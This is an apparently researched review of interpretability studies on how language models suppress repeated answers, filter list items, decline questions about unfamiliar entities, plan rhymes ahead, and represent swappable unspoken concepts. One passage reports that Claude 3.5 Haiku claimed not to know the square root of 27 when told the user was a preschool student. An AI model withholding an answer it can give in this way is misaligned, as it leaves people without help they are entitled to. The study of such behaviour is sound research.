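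A language model that always gave its best-supported answer might say "Beijing" three times when asked for three Chinese cities. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct avoid such repetition. They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only replies with three correct answers, which made up about 70 per cent of replies for countries and 10 to 15 per cent for artists and actors.

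The model could first check what it has listed and then recall only a new answer, or it could recall all the answers every time and suppress the ones it has already given. To find out which, Yan and Jia applied the logit lens to what each attention layer and each MLP adds at the last position. A component promotes "Beijing" if the vector it adds gives "Beijing" a positive score, and suppresses it if the score is negative.

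The results fit the second option. Attention in the middle layers mostly copies the subject, here "China", to the last position. From the middle layers onward, MLPs raise the scores of all three answers, including those already on the list. From about layer 28 of 32, both attention and MLPs lower the scores of answers already given. Suppose MLPs add 6 points to Beijing, 5 to Shanghai and 4 to Guangzhou at every step. Once Beijing is on the list, late layers subtract 4 points from it, so Shanghai has the highest score. At the next step they also subtract 4 points from Shanghai, which leaves Guangzhou highest.

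Yan and Jia tracked only the subject and the three answers the model went on to give, so they can't show that the model promotes every Chinese city it has learned. The MLPs might also be promoting cities in general, as MLPs in Pythia-2.8b promote a whole class of answers. Scores for cities in other countries would have helped rule this out. This explanation is less likely for songs, whose titles have little in common.

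To find out what triggers the suppression, they used Token Lens, which takes only the part of an attention layer's output that comes from chosen tokens and decodes it with the output matrix. When the chosen tokens were an answer already listed, this part lowered that answer's score in the last layers. When they were the subject, such as "China", it first raised the subject's score and then lowered it from about layer 28. Lowering it helps because the subject isn't a valid answer either.

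MLPs can't read other positions, so Yan and Jia tested them by blocking the last position's attention to the chosen tokens in every layer. Without access to "Beijing", the MLPs suppressed Beijing less, so they apparently amplify a signal that attention brings. They also promoted the remaining answers less, so the earlier answers help the model both recall new ones and avoid repetition. When the researchers instead blocked the last position's attention to itself, the MLPs raised all three answers more than usual, which looks like self-repair.

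Yan and Jia asked whether recall and suppression use different attention heads. They counted a head as promoting if it scored the subject or any answer more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer, and as suppressing if it scored any of them that far below. Heads that often promoted also tended to suppress, so the two processes may not be independent. This would be evidence against a separate filtering step, but the measure is crude. A head that writes large vectors will often pass both thresholds whatever its role, and a head that raises "Shanghai" and lowers "China" also counts as doing both.

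### Picking an item from a list

The best evidence for a reusable filter comes from tasks where the candidates are in the prompt. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit. At the last token of the prompt, a small group of heads in the middle of the network's 80 layers attended mainly to "Peach". The researchers call these filter heads.

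The researchers propose that a filter head's query carries the condition, such as "is a fruit", and that each item's key carries that item's properties. To test this, they saved the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a run on a different list, where the question asked for a vehicle. If the queries carry the condition, the model should pick the fruit from the new list.

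Changing one head usually had too little effect, because the other filter heads still searched for a vehicle and backup mechanisms could offset the change. The researchers therefore trained a mask to find a small set of heads whose queries together switched the answer. It selected 79 heads, fewer than 2 per cent of the total. They located these heads with questions about types of object, then tested the same heads on other conditions:

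| Condition | Transfers that produced the predicted item |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

A transfer counted as a success if the predicted item became the most probable item on the list. Moving the queries of 79 random heads never succeeded. A search for the most effective heads could find a set that happens to work on one task but doesn't normally play this role, though it would be surprising if that set also worked on professions. The heads also worked across languages and list formats, and the success rate stayed close to 80 per cent when the list had seven wrong items.

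The figures for landmarks and nationalities may be lower because the keys lack the needed information. A head can select a person from China only if the vector at that person's name already represents the nationality. When the researchers put an instruction to recall this information before the list, success rose to 67 per cent for landmarks and 63 per cent for nationalities. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of subject enrichment. The rhyme result shows that these heads handle only conditions based on meaning.

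Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether the queries carried a condition, such as being a fruit, or a particular answer. A query containing "Plum" could match "Apple" better than "Watch" because plums and apples are similar, so they took queries from prompts whose lists contained no item that met the condition. These queries still produced the predicted item 80 per cent of the time. In another test, they moved the query for fruit and swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78 per cent of cases, as it should if the keys carry the items' properties. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the heads select an item of either kind 65 per cent of the time.

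The model also needs these heads for selection. When the researchers stopped the heads from bringing information to the last token, accuracy fell from 100 to 22.5 per cent, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6 per cent. Accuracy also fell below 15 per cent on tasks that involved finding the first or last item of a given type. But it was still 90 per cent for counting matching items and 99 per cent for checking whether there were any, each with its own set of heads disabled. The model must do much of the computation for those tasks in some other way.

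Sen Sharma and colleagues also demonstrated filtering in ordinary text. When a prompt ended by asking which of the preceding statements were false, the filter heads attended to the last tokens of the false statements.

All this applies when the question follows the list. When the question comes first, the model is just as accurate, but moving the queries from one such prompt to another has almost no effect. This is because tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the vector at "Peach" can depend on the question only if the question comes first. In that case, the model can already check at "Peach" whether the item is a fruit and mark it as a match.

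The researchers tested this by replacing the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word from neutral text, which should erase any mark. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent with the question first but stayed at 96 per cent with the question last. They then replaced each item's vectors with those from a different prompt, in which exactly one item had been a match. The model switched to the item marked in that prompt when the question came first, but the replacement made almost no difference when the question came last. The filter heads remain partly active when the question comes first, so the model can use both strategies at once.

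For pipeline models, the filter heads are good evidence of a specialised component, because researchers can extract its condition, apply it to new material and predict the result. But a head's attention weights determine which item it copies, so it selects and retrieves in one step rather than retrieving several candidates and then rejecting the wrong ones. It is less clear what the heads pass on, because moving their outputs supported both the selected item and whichever item was at the same place in the list.

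### Ruling out a repeated name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Both names are plausible, so the model has to exclude the one that appears twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. Some heads copy names to the last position, while suppression heads keep the score of "John" low by reducing the copying heads' attention to the repeated name. In the lists of cities, by contrast, the model first promotes the repeated answer and then suppresses it. Wang and colleagues also found backup heads that become active when the usual copying heads are disabled.

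Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how name suppression develops during training. They used Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because these have public snapshots from throughout their training. Accuracy in choosing between the two names at first fell below the 50 per cent expected by chance. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the smallest model preferred the right name on only 32 per cent of prompts, although its predictions on ordinary text were improving. The drop also occurred in all nine other training runs of that model that they checked.

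At this stage, some attention heads already copied "John" to the last position. Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts that didn't repeat a name, and the preference moved towards "Mary" in all three models. When they changed only the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name. So these heads copy a particular name rather than just favouring names in general.

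In the smallest model, the head that ends up suppressing the repeated name most was almost inactive earlier in training, giving less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later it gave 85 per cent, and by the end of training it gave 93 per cent. Its output also points away from the repeated name, which directly lowers that name's score.

The researchers then transplanted the finished head's weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy in the smallest model rose from 32 to 69 per cent. Across the three models, the transplant closed between 35 and 68 per cent of the gap in preference between the early and finished versions. Because the head works in a much less trained network, it must be fairly self-contained. But it is only part of the filter, because the finished models still chose the right name on 78 to 99 per cent of prompts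 when the researchers replaced its output with an average. It comes before the end of the network, in the ninth of 12 layers in the smallest model and the 13th of 24 in the middle one.

The reason copying develops before suppression is unknown. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or that the training data may determine the order. They found the same order in two GPT-2 models, but the detailed account covers only small Pythia models and one type of sentence.

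Models can also choose between two candidates without a head that specialises in excluding one. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia and GPT-2 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. In Pythia-1.4b, one head in layer 15 supported the memorised answer, "Warsaw", and another in layer 19 supported "London". Models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in the training text, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones.

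When Yu and colleagues multiplied the values carried by the layer 15 head by −0.7, the model gave the city from the prompt in 88 per cent of cases and the memorised one in only 4 per cent. A negative factor makes the head count against "Warsaw" instead of for it, so this overstates the head's normal effect. The result is still consistent with two competing sources of support, much like the additive account of recall.

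### Declining to answer

A model can also hold back an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "cannot answer" features that are active by default. When a prompt names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, known-entity features suppress them and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, the "cannot answer" features stay active and the model declines.

The model can suppress the default even when it has no answer. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar enough to activate the known-entity features. These features suppress the default even if the model can't retrieve the requested fact about him, so it may make up an answer. Lindsey and colleagues propose such misfires as a cause of hallucinations.

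Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguished the two groups at the last token of the name. To find a known-entity feature that worked for all four types, they chose the one with the highest value of

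min over types of (share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active).

They found an unknown-entity feature in the same way, with the two shares reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best distinguished known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

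The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model declined some of them. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Amplifying the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a made-up athlete. The vectors added to amplify the features were about twice as long as the residual stream, far outside the normal range.

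Removing the unknown-entity direction is a better test of what the model normally uses. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write in that direction, refusals fell sharply. They had found the direction in the base model, before chat training, so they suggest that chat training taught the model to refuse by reusing an existing signal. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

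Ferrando and colleagues found that the signal also affects recall. Heads that extract attributes from a name attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and amplifying the known-entity feature increased it. So when the model doesn't recognise an entity, it tends to decline to answer and also retrieves attributes less strongly.

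Unlike the filter in pipeline models, which checks a retrieved answer, this gate depends on whether the model recognises the entity. A model can learn a footballer's club and country without learning his date of birth. If his name appears in the prompt before the request for that date, the features at the name can't depend on which fact is requested. They can indicate that the model has learned something about him, but not whether it has learned his date of birth. One would expect such a gate to produce errors like the Karpathy misfire.

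A separate signal may be closer to a check on the answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that the chat version of the older Gemma 2B had answered, and searched for features whose activity just before the reply differed between right and wrong answers. The best one was more active before wrong answers, and separated them from right ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The researchers didn't test whether changing this feature alters the reply, so it may predict errors without helping to prevent them.

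Models can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to what they know. In an experiment published on Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it didn't know the square root of 27 after being told it was a preschool student. It correctly answered 3√3 when told it was a graduate student or given no role. An "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to recognise something or lacks the answer.

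These results support the pipeline view's claims that selection can have its own components and that a model can suppress candidates after promoting them. They are evidence against a single filter at the end, because models also select items as they retrieve them, mark matches while reading a list, and decline to answer because a name is unfamiliar, without checking a retrieved answer.

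## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

In the cases so far, the model used an intermediate answer to predict the next token, but a rhyme comes at the end of a line. To plan the second line of a couplet, a model has to select the last word before it writes the first word, then choose the words in between to lead up to it. Without planning, it would write the line word by word and select a rhyme only when it reached the end.

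The model generates each token in a separate forward pass, so a plan it forms in one pass must be available in later ones. This is possible because the software usually stores the activations from earlier positions, and attention heads can read them. A representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line can therefore affect every word of the second.

### Preparing for later tokens

Training scores a model on each next-token prediction, so it isn't obvious why the model would learn to prepare for later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why activations often contain information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless for the current prediction but will help with a later one. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the current prediction also happens to help with later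 ones. For example, a representation that the text is in French is useful at every token, so the model can compute it early without planning ahead.

Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because an error at one position also changes how the model computes at earlier positions. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position *i*, and ℓⱼ for the error at position *j*, the training signal is

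Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ_{j>i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ).

The first term rewards good predictions at the current position, and the second rewards computations that help with later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed the second term, a method they call myopic training. A model trained this way can still use earlier activations, but training doesn't reward it for making them useful later.

The first test was an artificial task in which preparation helps. Each position receives a random number *x*. The model usually has to return *x*, but occasionally it has to return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer model can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better if it computes each sine when the number arrives. Models with ordinary training learned to do this, even when the sum was required at only 1 per cent of positions. Their scaled errors were between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic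 models had errors of about 1 or more, not much better than the 1.26 they would get by always answering zero.

The result was different on ordinary text. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 when it couldn't use earlier positions. The myopic model kept 94 per cent of the benefit of reading earlier activations, which suggests that most of that benefit comes from breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the training texts were only 64 tokens long, and a skill that matters only in poems would barely change the average loss on ordinary text.

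*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested whether pre-caching explains why researchers can predict later tokens from a model's activations. In Gemma 2, the features most associated with pre-caching contributed less to predicting tokens up to five positions ahead than the features that serve the model's current prediction. Being able to decode a future word is therefore poor evidence that the model planned it.

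How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that produced strings from an artificial grammar had information mainly about the next few tokens before they began to write, while models that had to find a path had much more information about later steps.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and for the meaning combining at the last word to select "rabbit".

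Instead, their attribution graph led back to the line break after the first line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model wrote any of the second line. These features then contributed to a feature for saying "rabbit" just before the model produced the word.

The graph alone doesn't rule out improvisation, because the early features might have little influence on the final choice. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time and measured the probability that the last word would change. Only the intervention at the line break had an effect. If the model had chosen the rhyme at the end of the line, a change that early shouldn't have mattered.

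The researchers next looked at the word "like", halfway through the line. In the graph, the "rabbit" features support features for comparisons, which support "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. In one example, recounted in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is the best evidence of planning in the experiment, because a representation that only supplied the last word would have left "His hunger was like a starving" unchanged and put "habit" after it.

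Lindsey and colleagues also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. One published success ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

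The 70 per cent figure measures how well a plan from outside can take over a line, not how often the model plans by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their dictionary of features lacks some of the words. As Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?*, they also didn't report how strongly they activated the added features, so it is hard to tell how far the model was from its normal state. Researchers have since used the Jacobian lens to swap a planned rhyme in a Claude model, which the next section covers.

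### Planning one word ahead

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to produce earlier words that make the later one fit (backward planning). A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin at the word "Texas". That could satisfy the first condition, but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

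One simple test requires planning only one word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". The test covered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. The largest model had active features for "accountant" before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made a correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many mistakes, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

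Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention while holding all other features fixed, to test whether the features for "accountant" raise the score of "an" directly, as a learned association. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

Models also planned when they chose between "is" and "are" before a number, although smaller models sometimes wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog" even when they could work out the number. Results were worse for the Spanish articles "el" and "la". In that task, the planning features represented the noun in English, which may be why they helped little with its grammatical gender.

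Maar and colleagues found one-word planning in a wider range of models. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added a vector at the question mark of each prompt to steer the model from one noun to another, such as from "eye" to "heart". The answers then used "an" less often and "a" more often, which matched the new noun. The smallest models may therefore be able to fit an article to a planned noun when researchers strengthen the plan, even if their own plans are too weak to affect the article.

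### Rhymes in open models

The results differ more for a whole line of verse. Maar and colleagues computed the average difference between activations on first lines that end in one rhyme and those that end in another. They added 1.5 times this difference at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. In most models, the second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as it ended in the original rhyme without this change. For example, Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "light" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

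The new rhyme alone is not evidence of planning, because steering at "wing" changes the model's representation of the word it has to rhyme with. A model that attended to that word only at the end of its line would also produce the new rhyme. To test for planning, Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what remained. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even without a first line to rhyme with, so the words before the rhyme must have been leading up to it. But a phrase such as "in a golden" is enough to suggest "light", so the model may have begun preparing the rhyme only a few words before the end.

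The couplets in Hanna and Ameisen's study fit this explanation. The larger Qwen3 models they tested showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of the line, features that represent that position caused attention heads to attend to the first line and copy the sound of its last word. Changing the sound features at the end of the first line made the 14-billion-parameter model rhyme with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, compared with its normal success rate of about 60 per cent.

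To check for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the new line and the original, then had the steered model complete each. If the new line had been written to lead to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often than the original did, but there was no clear difference. In a small minority of couplets, the largest models had a feature for a particular word shortly before they wrote it, such as "night" before "in the night". The researchers think these cases may be the beginnings of planning over short phrases.

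### What the line break carries

The line break is a useful place to test for planning because it doesn't contain the word the model has to rhyme with. If replacing the activation there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position and used it later. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

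Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes worked much better at the line break than at the first words of the new line, and this advantage tended to grow with model size. But in ordinary prose, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Jacopin did a similar experiment with Gemma 2 2B, replacing the activation in every layer at once. The table compares the results of both experiments with those for Claude.

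| Model | Change at the line break | Lines that ended in the new word or rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned word added | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Activation replaced in one layer | Up to 63% |
| Qwen3 32B | Activation replaced in one layer | Near 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Activation replaced in one layer | Near 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Activation replaced in all layers | 0.9%, against 0.3% with no change |

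The interventions differ, so the two high figures aren't directly comparable. A probe could read the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but neither model used that information. Both relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break, since Llama 3.1 70B is the largest open model in the table. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

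In Gemma 3 27B, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Replacing the activation at the last word changes the rhyme in earlier layers but loses most of its effect in later ones, where replacing the activation at the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of lines. The estimates come from five pairs of prompts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 63 per cent figure runs from 48 to 78 per cent.

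Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that are important for the next stage, from the end of the first line to the words of the second. In four couplets, setting these heads' activity to what it was under steering reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the output only towards the end of the second line.

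Storing a rhyme sound at the line break is a more limited form of planning than Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features represented particular words and changed the structure of the line. Ma and Rui's measure counts only the final rhyme, so it shows forward planning in Gemma 3 27B but doesn't show that the model chooses the earlier words to lead up to that rhyme.

Jacopin's experiments also show how an intervention can produce what looks like a failed plan. He added features for new rhyme words at the line break in four small open models. In one set of 720 lines by Gemma 2 2B, the added word "around" became the first word of the line 703 times, but the rhyme stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", where the poem called for a rhyme with "about". Jacopin chose the features by the words they promote, so they may be features for saying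 a word immediately rather than for planning it. Replacing the whole activation avoids this problem, but it also left the rhyme unchanged in the only model where he could test it. He concludes that he did not recover the plan at this scale, which does not show that small models have none.

We don't know how large a model must be to plan whole lines, partly because Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Current evidence suggests that many open models can prepare a short phrase or an article such as "a" or "an", and that a few move information about the rhyme to the line break. Only the Claude experiment shows a specific last word shaping most of a line.

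This supports the pipeline claim that a model can pass on an explicit intermediate answer. However, the answer here concerns future output, and stored activations preserve it over several forward passes. An account of stages within a single pass leaves this out.

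## Swapping unspoken concepts in Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic read unspoken words from newer Claude models and exchanged one word for another during a forward pass. The team used a Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. An activation that points in this direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later in the text. The J-lens starts from the model's own vocabulary, whereas finding the planned word "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku required a separate network with millions of features, and researchers then had to label the ones that mattered. Most of the J-lens experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

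### From a middle layer to a word

A small change to the residual stream at one token position in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. Each entry is the rate at which one number in a final vector changes as one number in the middle-layer vector changes.

The Jacobian differs from one text to another, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

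*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*),

where *h*(*l*, *t*) is the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*. The average covers all positions *t*, all positions *t*′ from *t* onward, and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer, which the researchers compute once for each model. To read an activation *h*, they use this matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

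lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*)),

where *U* is the output matrix and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranking of all tokens in the vocabulary.

Averaging the Jacobian across contexts separates what a direction represents from what the model does with it in one context. Suppose a direction for spiders raises the score of "spider" by 1 point in each of ten contexts, and in just one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "8" by 5 points. The Jacobian for that context alone would label the direction "8". Averaged over all ten contexts, the direction adds 1 point to "spider" and half a point to "8", so the lens labels it "spider".

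The logit lens is the special case in which *J*ₗ is the identity matrix, so it assumes that a direction means the same in a middle layer as in the last one. This is roughly true near the end of the network, where the logit lens and the J-lens agree. The tuned lens tends to skip intermediate answers because it is trained to predict the final output. On one prompt with the intermediate answer "Mars" and the final answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens already showed "red" 38 per cent of the way through the network. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in the lower layers.

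Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate answers. The J-lens did best on all six, though only modestly better than the logit lens on two-hop questions. On those questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate answer changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

### From spider to ant

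The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify the animal before giving the number. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers swapped it for "ant".

They first measured how much of each J-lens vector the activation contains. If *V* is a matrix with the vectors for "spider" and "ant" as its columns, these two amounts, or coordinates, are *c* = *V*⁺*h*, where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*. The new activation is

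*h*′ = *h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*),

where *c*′ contains the same two numbers in reverse order. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything outside the plane of these two vectors stays the same. The researchers made this change at every token position, and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

Unlike the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, the swap gives "ant" only as much strength as "spider" had, and the researchers could predict the new answer.

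A similar swap changed a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", which is a sign of backward planning, as in the earlier rabbit experiment. In another example, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Replacing the English words "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" in the middle layers changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

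### Whether the intermediate comes before the answer

The researchers then tried the swap on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each intermediate answer with a random one of the same type. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The result from the Dallas example therefore extends to similar questions and to more than one model.

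The swap could also work because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" some of the vector for "6", so that swapping the animals also swaps the answers directly. In that case, swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, however, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network. This supports the idea that the model first finds the animal and then the number of legs. It is also stronger evidence about order than the layer-order inversion in Llama 3 8B, which is based only on decoding.

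A longer calculation showed the same order. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. All three numbers were absent from the J-lens readout in the first third of the network, then began to rise together. 21 ranked first about 71 per cent of the way through, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the model used the numbers at the same depths. This is a single calculation, but in it two unwritten intermediate answers appeared in the right order within one forward pass.

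### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so researchers could write almost any activation as a combination of J-lens vectors if they used enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as all activations of the form

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ, with every *a* ≥ 0,

where the *v*s are any *k* J-lens vectors and *k* is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the closest such combination, and the rest is the remainder. Since each choice of vectors gives a different combination, the J-space isn't a flat region like an ordinary subspace.

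To find out whether the model depends on this component in particular, the researchers represented intermediate answers without using the J-lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations from several prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different things about it. They then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The J-space component of the resulting vectors typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of their variance. On 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers swapped either this component or the remainder:

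| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

When the researchers swapped only the remainder (second-to-last row), later layers apparently worked out the new concept from it and wrote that concept into the J-space. Blocking that step removed most of the effect (last row).

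The method favors the J-space component to some extent, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on the output. But this bias alone would only make the model more likely to say "France" after a swap from China to France. In this experiment, the model gave answers that follow from France, which suggests that later components used the concept to continue the calculation.

The J-space component also mattered when the model had to name something it had thought of. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another just before it answered. When they swapped J-lens vectors, the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials. They also split other representations of the same items into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component had this effect in 59 per cent of trials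 and swapping the remainder in 5 per cent, even though the researchers made all the changes equally large.

### One concept, many questions

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

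If the J-space works like this, many different lookups should be able to use the same representation of a country. The researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China", using the same swap for prompts that asked for the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the correct answer for China each time.

They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each. The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent). When they doubled the size of the change, it came first in 101 (53 per cent). Success with the doubled change is weaker evidence of how the model normally works, because in the spider example doubling would leave "spider" at −3 units and "ant" at 9.

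Swaps worked best for countries, whose J-lens vectors were strongly present before the intervention, and poorly for number words, whose vectors were only weakly present. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

Gurnee and colleagues examined the model's weights for signs that many components read J-space content. In the middle layers, a typical MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction. They also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-lens vectors between positions especially faithfully. Disabling these heads changed the most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. The effect was much larger in a test where the researchers added a concept to the activations at the user's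 message and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials normally and in 9 per cent with these heads disabled.

### Tasks that do without it

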